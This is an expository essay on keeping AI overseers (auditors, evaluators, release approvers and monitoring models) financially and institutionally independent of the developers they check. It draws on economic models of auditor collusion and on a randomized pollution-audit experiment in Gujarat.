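# Independent and adversarial oversight of AI: separating the overseer's money and incentives from the system it checks

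## What it means for an overseer to be independent

AI oversight means checking an AI system, or the company that builds it, and then reporting on it or stopping it. Overseers include auditors, outside testing organisations, government institutes, employees who can refuse a release and, increasingly, other AI models. For oversight to be independent, whoever checks a system or its developer should not owe their pay, post, promotion or training to the standards that reward what they are checking. Older industries already apply this principle in part. It is hard to apply because an overseer can depend on a developer in several ways at once, and cutting one tie often leaves the others in place.

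### One release decision

At Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, the executive who must sign off on a model's release receives part of their pay in company shares. Under the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, staff draft a Risk Report every three to six months and gather criticism of it inside the company. The report then goes to the chief executive and a designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer. These two make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans to develop or deploy models. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the board, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to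 the risk that other companies' models already pose.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, holds about 240.6 million shares, including some stock options and share awards. *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) values the holding at about $14.2 billion, using the price from the company's last private funding round. A one percent move in that price changes the value of his holding by about $142 million.

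An overseer is a person, organisation or model that checks an AI system or its developer and either reports on it or can stop it. In this arrangement, the overseers are the chief executive and the officer. The overseen party is the AI system being checked, or the company that builds it. The sign-off is an approval gate, a point where an action or release cannot go ahead until someone agrees to it. A fitness function is whatever decides whether an overseer thrives. For people and firms, this is fees, reappointment and career, and for a model it is training reward. Amodei's fitness function includes the share price, and he runs the company whose plans he is approving.

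A shareholder may still refuse to approve a dangerous release. A disaster would probably wreck the share price too, and Anthropic's founders have promised to give away most of their wealth. But a share price mostly tracks harm to the company, while much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. The cost of a delay also comes sooner and is more certain than the cost of an accident. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, describes a hypothetical launch in which the safety team wants more testing, the sales team has promised delivery, and the finance chief expects a shortfall for the quarter. If the board will not accept a missed target, the safety team ends up arguing with people whose targets depend on the launch. Sharma, who works on international AI standards, recommends that boards name in advance who can impose a pause, model the cost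 of a 90-day delay before approving a launch, and set consequences for managers who bypass a safeguard. Requiring approval for a launch does little good if financial pressure prevents everyone involved from refusing.

### Five ways to depend on the overseen party

An overseer can depend on the party it oversees for money, getting and keeping its position, access to information, freedom to publish, and a future career. Discussions of independence tend to start with money and sometimes cover nothing else.

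The most developed rules on independence concern money. Accountants' international ethics code prohibits auditors from holding a financial interest in an audit client because, as the International Federation of Accountants' *Exploring the IESBA Code* explains, no safeguard can reduce some threats to an acceptable level. Fees are harder to deal with than shares. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the most advanced AI developers, holds that an auditor's payment should never depend on the result. It adds that a flat fee is not enough, because the auditor may still believe that next year's work, or continued access, depends on a favourable finding. It also recommends that audit firms avoid relying on any single client for a material share of revenue. Other fields often set that limit at 10 or 15 percent of annual fees, which may be too strict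 for AI because there are so few frontier developers to audit.

A flat fee doesn't change who has the power to appoint and dismiss the overseer. In an example from IFAC, a chief executive threatens to fire the audit firm if it takes extra time to examine overseas transfers. The auditor is under pressure even though the fee stays the same.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, describes a trust whose "financially disinterested trustees" can elect and remove a majority of directors through a class of stock with no economic rights. But as Mowshowitz (2026) reads it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If that reading is right, the trustees can lose a dispute to people who gain a great deal when the share price rises.

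*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independent evaluation as exercising judgement and communicating findings without undue influence from developers or from whoever supplies the testing infrastructure. It also requires that the evaluator have the means to run and repeat tests and be able to keep doing so over time. The paper opens with a 2025 joint test of AI agents by several governments' AI safety institutes. Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, and its staff are listed among the report's authors. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and the published documents do not show Kenya running any models. To the extent that Kenya was dependent, it depended on fellow institutes, not on a developer's money.

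Adan and colleagues also examined twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and found that teams with authority over a test's design, but not over the infrastructure, never reached more than partial independence. That result follows in part from their definition, which already counts control of resources as a component of independence. Even so, an evaluator whose access someone else can withdraw has a reason to be careful about what it finds. Limited access also restricts what an evaluator can examine. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, spent six days inside OpenAI as embedded evaluators (outside staff working within the developer) to investigate an incident, but could not query the model involved.

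An evaluator can have full access to a system and still be unable to disclose what it finds. Developers commonly want a redaction right, a contractual power to remove non-public information from an evaluator's report. Charnock and colleagues accept a narrow version if the evaluator keeps editorial control, so that the developer cannot remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

A career tie can exist without a contract. An evaluator who hopes to work at a developer next year has a reason to stay on good terms with it today, even with no shares, no fee and full access. The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, during which a person may not move between the audit firm and the company it audits. Brundage and colleagues want such periods in both directions, but they concede that the pool of experts is small. Where a long period would exclude too many people, they would let recent company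 employees work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task, but not in the lead role.

Anthropic's rules for the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports address all five ties but only partly cut each one. The rule on appointment is recent. A change that Anthropic (2026) logged on April 29, 2026 gave the trust the power to approve the company's choice of reviewers.

| Tie | What the policy cuts | What remains |
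| --- | --- | --- |
| Money | The reviewing organisation, the reviewers and their superiors may have no financial interest in Anthropic | A reviewer may earn revenue from Anthropic and similar companies, so long as it does not depend on them entirely |
| Appointment | The trust must approve the choice | Anthropic makes the selection |
| Access | Reviewers get the report with only legally necessary redactions | They assess a report that Anthropic wrote, with some follow-up questions |
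| Publication | Reviewers may criticise the report and the company's conduct during the review | They may not disclose confidential information |
| Career | Reviewers may have no close personal relationships with anyone at Anthropic | The policy has no rule about taking a job there later |

The policy applies no comparable test of financial interest to the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer, who have the power to stop a release. The reviewers have looser ties to the company but can only comment.

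### Having no stake, and having the opposite stake

Independence means having no stake in a favourable result. Oversight is adversarial when the overseer gains by finding faults that the overseen party would rather it missed. A bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders for each flaw they report, is adversarial because the outsiders earn money only by finding flaws. They are not independent, though, because they take the company's money and work under its rules. A judge with a fixed salary and a secure post is independent but gains nothing from either verdict.

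The two ideas can conflict. A rule that pay must never depend on results removes an auditor's financial reason to approve a system, but it also rules out paying the auditor for each fault found. Brundage and colleagues combine the two ideas by keeping auditors' pay independent of their findings and, in the most demanding form of audit they describe, adding bounties for whistleblowers who reveal undisclosed computing power or theft. This arrangement seems sensible only if someone neutral checks the claims, because a person who earns money from faults also has a reason to exaggerate them.

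Both ideas appear in James Madison's *The Federalist 51* (1788). Madison argued that members of each branch of government should have as little say as possible in appointing members of the others, and should depend on them as little as possible for their pay. He also wanted the branches to have rival interests, so that officials would have personal motives to resist encroachment: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." He made an exception for judges, whom other branches could appoint, because permanent tenure would soon remove any sense of dependence on whoever had chosen them.

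Accountants also distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance. IFAC describes independence in fact as a state of mind free from influence, but holds that an auditor must also appear independent, judged by what a reasonable and informed third party would conclude. The profession groups threats to independence into five categories: self-interest, self-review (checking one's own earlier work), advocacy for the client, familiarity and intimidation.

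Outsiders have to judge an auditor's independence mostly by appearance, because they can inspect a shareholding, a contract or a family connection but not the auditor's state of mind. An auditor who owns a few of a client's shares may be fair-minded and still fail the test. More worryingly, an auditor who privately hopes for a job offer from the client can pass every check, because rules about appearance catch only the ties that leave a record.

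### From self-assessment to an assigned auditor

The common arrangements form a rough ladder, ordered by how much of the overseer's money and appointment the overseen party controls.

Self-assessment, in which the people who build a model also judge whether it is safe, is the least independent form of oversight. Brundage and colleagues see a structural conflict of interest here, because the same company pursues capability, speed and market position while deciding when its own product is too risky to release.

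An internal safety team or audit department improves on this by separating the checkers from the product staff, but both groups still share an employer. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on such teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule, and they consider internal audit alone too dependent to give outsiders credible assurance.

The next arrangement is the client-pays model, in which a company chooses and pays its own outside auditor. An Illinois law, SB 315, uses this model. Charnock and colleagues note that it requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year for an independent audit of their compliance. The auditor is a separate firm with other clients and a reputation to protect, but the developer can hire a different one next time.

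In the most independent arrangement, someone other than the company pays the auditor and assigns it to the company. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four assurance levels, by how little the auditor must take on trust. They ask for standard disclosure of conflicts of interest at the first level, and for cooling-off periods, diversified revenue and published terms of engagement at the second. The third level is the first to require payment from a source other than the audited company. They recommend the first two levels for now and think the third is very difficult today. Their near-term proposal therefore leaves client payment in place, although they also call for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

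*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) discusses the same separation for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government would license to certify AI developers against set safety outcomes. It covers how to collect and allocate a fund's money, and how to select the IVOs that qualify.

Greater independence does not improve every part of oversight. Internal staff usually see far more than any outsider, and an auditor with no financial conflicts but only public access to the model may learn very little. Economic models of auditing explain formally why it matters so much who pays and appoints the auditor, but independence in both respects cannot make up for never seeing the relevant records.

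### Overseeing a company and overseeing a model's actions

All of these arrangements concern a company's risk reports, its safeguards or its decision to release a model. Other overseers watch what a model does. For example, an engineer may have to approve a command before an AI agent runs it, or a monitoring model may read the agent's actions and raise an alarm.

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) reserves "control" for operational measures before or during a system's use, and "oversight" for governance and review after the fact. By these definitions, a person who approves each action is exercising control, while an auditor who later reads the logs is exercising oversight. Here, "overseer" is used more broadly to cover both people, since either may depend on the party they are checking.

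In practice, overseers differ in how much time they have and how much they understand. A board can take weeks to review a release, while someone approving an agent's actions may have seconds, and some systems run too fast for a person to intervene at all. Manheim and Homewood warn that organisations sometimes put a human in the loop merely as a formality, in a system whose designers never meant to respect that person's judgement. Such a reviewer might have no shares or career at stake and still provide no real check.

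The five ties also differ when the overseer is a model. A monitor has no salary or career to protect, but the developer may select it, train it, and decide which actions it sees and who reads its alarms.

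## Why an overseer's incentives matter: the economic models

Economists usually model an overseer as someone who knows the truth and will keep quiet about it if paid enough. This assumption doesn't fit the many auditors who report bad news even when they lose a client for it, but it lets economists work out how large the temptation is and how far a change in pay, penalties or appointment would reduce it. Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, complain that contract theory had generally treated supervisors as devices that simply act in their employer's interest. They credit the economist Jean Tirole with developing, in 1986, the first model of bribes in a hierarchy where one person supervises another on behalf of a third.

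### The price of a supervisor's silence

In Tirole's model, an agent does work that benefits a principal, and a supervisor checks the agent on the principal's behalf because the principal can't observe the work closely. In AI oversight, the principal could be a regulator acting for the public, the agent a developer, and the supervisor an auditor.

The agent knows whether its circumstances are favourable or unfavourable. The principal sees only output, which depends on both circumstances and effort. An agent in favourable circumstances can therefore work less, produce as much as a hard-working agent in unfavourable circumstances, and collect the same pay. Economists call this gain an informational rent. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of the agent's circumstances and sometimes learns nothing. Tirole assumes that supervisors can't forge proof but can hide it by claiming to have found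 nothing. Before the supervisor reports, the agent may offer money for silence, and Tirole assumes that both sides will keep the bargain.

Suppose the supervisor has proof that the agent is making little effort. The agent would pay up to the whole rent, π, to keep the proof from the principal. The supervisor would accept any bribe above R, the reward the principal pays for the proof. If R is at least as large as π, the agent can't profitably buy the supervisor's silence.

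Two additions make the condition more realistic. Bribes are often inefficient, because a favour such as a future job may be worth less to the supervisor than it costs the agent, so let k be the share of each dollar that reaches the supervisor. There may also be a probability q that someone discovers the bargain and imposes a penalty F on the supervisor. Silence is then unprofitable to buy when

R + qF ≥ kπ.

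For example, suppose a developer would gain $10 million by hiding a defect, but only half the value of any favour reaches the auditor. The developer's best offer is then worth $5 million to the auditor. If the auditor faces a 10 percent chance of a $20 million penalty, the expected penalty is $2 million, so a $3 million reward for honest reporting offsets the rest of the offer.

A larger fine for unsafe releases gives the developer more to lose from an honest report, and so more reason to pay for a false one. In *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, Kofman and Lawarrée (1993) found this effect in a model of company auditing. Raising the manager's punishment raises the bribe he may offer, which makes collusion more expensive to prevent. A regulator that toughens penalties for developers may therefore also need to strengthen the auditor's incentive to report honestly.

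An agent can also pay a supervisor in advance not to monitor. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) add this bargain to Tirole's model in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, and find that the principal can ignore it if supervision is cheap and likely to turn up information. Testing an advanced AI model is often expensive and unlikely to turn up information, so an auditor who agrees to a narrow scope may be a bigger worry than one who suppresses a result.

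Tirole's condition gives the payment at which a supervisor profits from staying silent. It can't show how many real auditors would accept that payment, because every supervisor in the model cares only about money. Evidence in the model is also conclusive, whereas AI test results are often ambiguous, so an auditor who wants to please a developer can choose the more favorable interpretation without hiding anything.

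### Future fees in place of a bribe

A client rarely needs to bribe its auditor, because it can offer next year's contract. *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) builds a theory of auditor independence on the value of that future work. An auditor who already knows a client's business can audit it more cheaply than a newcomer can, so an established client brings in more than it costs to serve. DeAngelo calls this surplus a client-specific quasi-rent. The client can take it away by dismissing the auditor, which gives the client bargaining power.

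In an invented example, an audit firm finds a serious defect in a developer's safeguards. Future fees from the developer, after costs, are worth $5 million to the firm. If the firm reports the defect, there is a 60 percent chance that the developer will replace the firm. If it doesn't report the defect, it keeps the client, but there is a 10 percent chance that someone will later discover the omission, which would cost the firm $10 million.

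Reporting the defect costs the firm an expected 0.6 × $5 million, or $3 million. Staying silent costs an expected 0.1 × $10 million, or $1 million, so a firm that cares only about money stays silent. The table shows how much each figure would have to change, with the others fixed, for reporting to cost no more than staying silent.

| Figure | In the example | Needed for honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
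| Penalty for passing a defect | $10 million | $30 million |
| Chance of discovery | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Chance of dismissal after an adverse report | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Each change faces its own obstacle. A small evaluation firm may not have $30 million to lose, and any penalty beyond its assets adds no deterrence. A discovery rate of 0.3 requires someone to recheck a good share of the firm's work, or enough accidents to expose its failures. Lowering the chance of dismissal means taking some power from the developer. If a regulator assigned the auditor for a fixed term, that chance could fall close to zero, and the original $10 million penalty would be enough. The changes can also be combined. With a dismissal chance of 0.4 and a discovery rate of 0.2, the two costs are equal at $2 million.

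DeAngelo argues that large audit firms are more independent. A firm that cheats for one client risks losing the others if it is caught, so the fees from those other clients act as a bond. Suppose the firm in the example has ten other clients, each worth $5 million, and would lose half of them after a scandal. Discovery would then cost the firm $35 million instead of $10 million. The expected cost of silence rises to $3.5 million, so the firm reports the defect.

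The bond is much weaker for a specialist in frontier AI. If the firm has only two other clients of the same size and would lose both if its silence were discovered, it would lose $20 million, so the expected cost of silence is only $2 million. Brundage and colleagues saw the small number of frontier developers as an obstacle to capping an auditor's dependence on any one client. That small number also weakens DeAngelo's safeguard, because the auditor has few other clients to lose.

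DeAngelo's argument also depends on other clients leaving an auditor whose failures become public. Some might leave if investors or insurers stopped trusting the auditor's reports. But a developer that wants an easy audit might be drawn to an auditor known for leniency. An audit firm also does not always act as a single decision maker. A partner whose bonus depends on one large client may give little weight to losses that would fall on colleagues.

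### Paying enforcers to be honest

A valuable job can give the person who holds it a reason to stay honest. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, considered how to pay people who enforce the law when offenders can bribe them. One method is to monitor their performance and pay them higher wages, so that the job is too valuable to risk by taking a bribe.

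The size of the premium follows from a simple comparison. Let w be the enforcer's wage, v what they could earn elsewhere, b the bribe, and p the probability that the employer discovers it, in which case the enforcer loses both the bribe and the job. Honesty pays w. Taking the bribe pays w + b with probability 1 − p, and v with probability p. Honesty is therefore the better choice when

w − v ≥ b(1 − p)/p.

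High pay can't easily make up for poor monitoring. To protect against a $1 million bribe, an employer that detects half of all bribes must offer a pay premium of $1 million, and one that detects only a tenth must offer $9 million.

In this method, a valuable job makes the overseer more honest, while in DeAngelo's model a valuable client makes the auditor less honest, because the two differ in who can end the job. Higher pay gives an inspector more reason to be honest when a public employer dismisses people for dishonesty, but it gives an auditor less reason when the client dismisses people for reporting bad news. Paying AI evaluators better could therefore make them more or less honest, depending on who can replace them.

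Becker and Stigler's other method is to reward enforcers for catching offenders. They preferred this to penalising malfeasance, writing in a passage reproduced in *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* (2021) that the alternative, "which we think is preferable, rewards success." An enforcer who keeps the whole fine has no reason to accept a smaller bribe. This is Tirole's condition, with the fine as the reward. In the audit example, paying $2 million for a confirmed defect would cut the net cost of reporting from $3 million to $1 million, equal to the cost of silence.

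Becker and Stigler were willing to extend this to private law enforcement, in which enforcers who lost a case would reimburse the defendant's legal expenses. *The Private Enforcement of Law*, a reply that modelled competing, profit-seeking enforcers, concluded that private enforcement is clearly preferable in fewer areas than Becker and Stigler believed. Part of the difficulty is that an enforcer who earns money from offences may try to create more when there are too few.

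### False alarms

A reward for reporting violations also makes false reports profitable. Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, put bribery and false accusation into the same model and worked out which rewards would prevent each.

When a real offender faces a fine f, a bribe saves the offender f but costs the enforcer the reward r, so together they gain f − r. If the state detects a bribe with probability q and fines both of them, bribery stops once their combined expected fines are at least f − r. A higher reward makes bribery easier to deter because it reduces their joint gain.

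An enforcer who frames an innocent person collects the reward r unless the state finds out, in which case the enforcer forfeits the reward and pays a fine F. If the state detects framing with probability q, framing stops only if r is no more than qF/(1 − q).

These limits can be incompatible. Suppose every fine is $10,000 and the state detects a fifth of bribes and a fifth of false accusations. Preventing bribery then requires a reward of at least $6,000, while preventing framing requires a reward of at most $2,500. No reward prevents both, and a reward of $4,000 prevents neither. Polinsky and Shavell prove that the best reward lies at one of the two limits, so the state must generally tolerate either some bribery or some threats against innocent people. The exception is when the limits coincide, which happens with these fines if the state detects about 29 percent of both kinds of misconduct.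 A reward of about $4,140 then prevents both. Rewarding findings is therefore much safer when someone checks a good share of them.

False accusations also weaken the incentive to behave well. People decide whether to break a rule by comparing what happens to offenders with what happens to everyone else, so harming innocent people reduces the advantage of obeying it. In the paper's numerical example, honest enforcement deters anyone who would gain less than $1,100 from an offence. When enforcers take $7,000 bribes from offenders and extort the same amount from some innocent people, enforcement deters only those who would gain less than $539. Similarly, an AI developer has less reason to spend money on safety if careful developers attract nearly as many damaging reports as careless ones.

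Polinsky and Shavell conclude, surprisingly, that the state should not punish enforcers who extort money by threatening to frame people. In their model, punishing them either fails to stop the extortion and adds to the victim's costs, or leads them to carry out the threat. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that other assumptions can change the result.

The model fits honest mistakes less well. Its enforcer knows who is innocent, but an AI evaluator may in good faith report a danger that turns out to be a flaw in the test. A heavy penalty for false alarms would discourage invented findings, but also early warnings from people who aren't yet sure. *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* examines the same trade-off by counting correct and mistaken arrests under different incentives. It finds that balancing rewards for success with penalties for malfeasance minimises theft.

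Paying by the finding has two further problems. First, an enforcer who profits from violations loses income when people stop committing them. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* strengthens an earlier argument that such an enforcer may therefore be unwilling to monitor intensively. Second, paying by the finding favours work whose results are easy to count. Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, argues that public agencies should limit rewards for measurable results when those results compete with goals that are hard to measure. An evaluator paid for each successful attack on a model could submit dozens of minor variations and neglect a slow investigation into whether the model deceives its users.

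### Two opposed investigators

A fixed salary avoids these problems but gives an investigator no financial reason to search hard. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argue that when a decision has two sides, motivating two investigators with opposing aims to search thoroughly can cost less than motivating one neutral investigator to examine both sides.

A regulator might have to decide whether to tighten the limits on an AI model, relax them, or leave them alone. Evidence of danger would favour tightening the limits, and evidence that they serve no purpose would favour relaxing them. If both kinds of evidence turn up, or neither does, the regulator changes nothing. In this example, each search for one kind of evidence costs the investigator $100,000 in effort and succeeds 30 percent of the time. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003), which restates the model, explains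 that the regulator can't write an enforceable contract that pays for effort or evidence, so it can pay only according to its final decision.

A neutral investigator must get a fee when the limits change in either direction, since a fee for leaving them alone would reward doing nothing. Searching one side leads to a change 30 percent of the time, and searching both raises that only to 42 percent because the two findings sometimes cancel out. The second search costs $100,000 and adds only 12 percentage points to the chance of a fee, so the fee must be about $833,000 to make that search worthwhile. The expected payment is then $350,000 for two searches that cost $200,000.

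The regulator could instead hire two investigators, paying one a fee only if it tightens the limits and the other only if it relaxes them. Each earns the fee when their own search finds something and the other's does not, which happens 21 percent of the time. A fee of about $476,000 is enough to motivate each search. The expected payment is $100,000 per investigator, so the regulator gets the same information for $200,000. A neutral investigator also becomes harder to motivate as searches become more likely to succeed. When each search succeeds half the time, doing the second search doesn't raise the neutral investigator's chance of a fee, so no fee can induce them to do both.

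*Partisan Advocates* extends this line of work to contracts that can pay for information directly, and still finds partisan agents cheaper to hire than impartial ones. Tirole had earlier used the idea to explain why governments have ministries that each defend a particular interest. AI researchers have applied a similar idea to debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a judge.

The savings depend partly on timing. In Beniers and colleagues' model, the investigators have two periods in which to search. If one side finds evidence early, the other can at best restore the status quo, so it will stop searching unless its contract also rewards that outcome. But such a reward overpays the investigators, since they may collect it without having done any work. Having the sides search in turn solves this, because the regulator can set the later investigator's fee after seeing what the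 earlier one found. National budgets are often made this way, with spending ministries making their case before the finance ministry looks for cuts. The drawback is a slower decision or a less complete search.

A more serious difficulty is that advocates may hide evidence. Beniers and colleagues assume that advocates can't conceal or forge it, but a real advocate who finds evidence for the other side has a strong incentive to hide it. Beniers and colleagues also summarise a 1986 model by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts in which interested parties can conceal information but not alter it. In that model, a sophisticated decision maker notices what is missing and draws conclusions from its absence, while an unsophisticated one learns only what the parties present and so benefits from having several parties with conflicting interests.

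That protection works only if the opponent can find what the other side has hidden. An AI developer holds its own internal test results, training records and incident logs, and an outside critic may see none of them. Suppose limited access cuts the danger investigator's chance of success from 30 percent to 3 percent, while the opponent's stays the same. The fee needed to justify the search then rises from about $476,000 to about $4.8 million, and the investigator collects it roughly once in 48 attempts. The regulator's expected cost is still $100,000, but few research groups could survive on such irregular income. The regulator would also hear much more from one side than the other. The case for opposed investigators is much weaker when only one of them has access to the system.

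### Who oversees the overseer

An overseer who can be tempted needs monitoring, and so does the overseer's monitor. Polinsky and Shavell set this problem aside by assuming that nobody can bribe the people who detect bribery. Kofman and Lawarrée start their 1996 paper with the question "Who polices the police?" If nobody monitors a second supervisor, that supervisor will take bribes too, so the principal needs a third supervisor, then a fourth, and so on.

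Kofman and Lawarrée's 1993 model ends the sequence of checks with an external auditor, who costs money but never colludes with the manager. Internal auditors cost nothing but may collude. Because external audits are expensive, the best contract may use them only at random. Kofman and Lawarrée also find that auditors, even honest ones, are useful only if they have good information and the manager's liability is high.

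A developer could combine its own safety team with occasional outside checks on the same principle. In the earlier fee example, honesty required a 30 percent chance of discovery. If a second audit always found the defect and nothing else would reveal it, inspectors would need to repeat 30 percent of audits, or 60 percent if the second audit found the defect only half the time. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, included such checks, called back-checks, which are unannounced second measurements that test whether the original auditor told the truth.

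The 1993 model's weak point is its assumption that external auditors never collude. A regulator therefore can't use it to judge whether an outside firm that depends on the developer for fees would be honest, and DeAngelo's reasoning suggests that the firm might not be.

In the 1996 model, the principal sends two supervisors at once, both of whom would take a bribe, and pays a reward only when their reports disagree. The supervisor who can prove the truth collects the reward, and the one who lied suffers a penalty. Suppose the agent has $10 million to protect and can therefore offer each supervisor at most $5 million, while the reward and the penalty are each worth $6 million. If one supervisor lies, the other earns $6 million by telling the truth, which is more than the $5 million bribe. If one tells the truth, the other would get a $5 million bribe for lying but suffer a $6 million penalty.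 Both therefore do better by telling the truth, and the principal never has to pay the reward. A single supervisor, with no colleague to expose a lie, would need a reward of the full $10 million.

Because a second supervisor costs another salary, Kofman and Lawarrée also consider sending one only some of the time. This fails if the principal always or never tells supervisors whether they are first or second. It works if the principal sometimes tells the second supervisor, without the agent knowing when. A supervisor who knows that a colleague has already taken a bribe can earn a reward by exposing it, and so will demand more for silence than the agent can profitably pay.

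Kofman and Lawarrée acknowledge that the scheme requires the principal to stop the supervisors from communicating, and that collusion becomes more likely when the same people meet repeatedly. They think the principal can realistically isolate supervisors when there is a large pool to draw on. Frontier AI has few evaluators, and many of them know one another and repeatedly test the same companies' models.

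The scheme also requires each supervisor to learn the truth without error, so that a disagreement proves one of them lied. But two honest teams testing an AI model can get different results because they used different prompts or had different amounts of time. If a regulator punished whichever team it believed less, evaluators would have a reason to report what they expected the other team to find. A team that had found a rare but serious failure might then leave it out of its report.

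## Experiments that changed who pays and appoints auditors

The economic models predict that auditors will report more honestly if the companies they check can't choose or pay them and if someone rechecks their work. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested these changes together on industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The trial is unusually informative because it measured both what the auditors reported and what the plants emitted. Laboratory experiments have tested narrower questions, such as whether an auditor who wants to be accurate can be accurate while working for a client.

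### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court, which thought state inspections were failing, required the plants most likely to pollute to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each plant chose and paid its auditor. Auditors visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's air emissions and waste water, and sent their report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules limited a firm to three years in a row at the same plant and a team to 15 plants a year, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification.

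Low audit prices were a sign that the safeguards were failing. Plants under this system paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the required samples. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave most of them only a formal review.

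The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly placed 233 plants in a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 in the usual one. Under the new system, they randomly assigned each plant an auditor, whom it had to accept. A central pool of money, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced back-checks on a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days later. The colleges were certified for a different class of plants, so they did not compete with the auditors for clients.

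In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked some plants in the usual system without warning the auditors. The table compares the two systems at that point. Its figures for all pollutants are approximate because they combine several of the paper's estimates.

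| Measure | System | Auditors' readings | Back-checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Readings within the legal limit, all pollutants | Usual | 85% | 56% |
| | New | 67% | 62% |
| Particulate readings at 75 to 100 percent of the limit | Usual | 73% | 19% |
| | New | 39% | 14% |

Under the usual system, auditors overstated compliance by about 29 percentage points. Nearly three quarters of the readings they reported for particulates, a form of air pollution, were just below the limit, where a plant would pass without looking suspiciously clean. The back-checks found that 59 percent of these plants exceeded the particulate limit, compared with 7 percent in the auditors' reports. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, which suggests that auditors were writing down a plausible passing number instead of measuring.

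The new system cut the overstatement to about 5 percentage points, a fall of roughly 80 percent. Some false reporting continued, since auditors recorded far more particulate readings just below the limit than the back-checks found.

The same audit firms reported more honestly at plants where they worked under the new system's terms, so better firms joining the system can't explain the improvement. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings under the two systems and found that a reading was 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new one.

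About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by about 3 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

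Emissions fell while compliance barely changed because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts. The regulator rarely imposed its harshest penalties for small violations, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in less than 10 percent of cases when a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, compared with more than 70 percent when a reading was over ten times the limit.

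The estimated average reduction also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the usual system. Capping the top 1 percent of readings shrinks it from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings are genuine because those plants had long records of violations. They tentatively estimate the reform's costs at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300.

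The regulator later adopted part of the scheme. According to 3ie, which supported the study, Gujarat changed its rules in January 2015 so that auditors would be randomly assigned and checked for accuracy.

### Which change made the difference

The trial can't show how much separate funding achieved by itself, because the new system changed how auditors were appointed, raised their fee and added back-checks at the same time. The sample was too small to test each change separately.

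Duflo and colleagues also doubted that some of the changes would work alone. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still take a side payment from the plant. Back-checks would be less effective if plants kept choosing their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still attract business.

Auditors in the new system were already reporting higher pollution in the first year, when their pay was flat and inaccurate readings carried no stated penalty. Their reported pollution then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the usual system, just as pay for accuracy began. This suggests that the bonus mattered, although something else could have changed at the same time.

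There is also tentative evidence that back-checks had an effect of their own. Audit firms that had recently had a back-check at a plant in the new system reported more accurately at plants in the usual system, where the client still chose and paid them. They may have realised that someone could check their work there too. The extra income from the higher fee probably didn't make auditors honest, because firms working under both systems had that income whichever plant they were auditing.

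Paying AI auditors from a pooled fund without rechecking their work would copy only part of what worked in Gujarat.

Mayhew and Pike (2004), in *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, set up experimental markets in which either managers or investors could hire and fire the auditor. Auditors committed fewer violations of independence when investors had that power. The laboratory setting let Mayhew and Pike change the method of appointment while keeping everything else the same. They could also observe violations directly, whereas outsiders can rarely tell what a real auditor knew.

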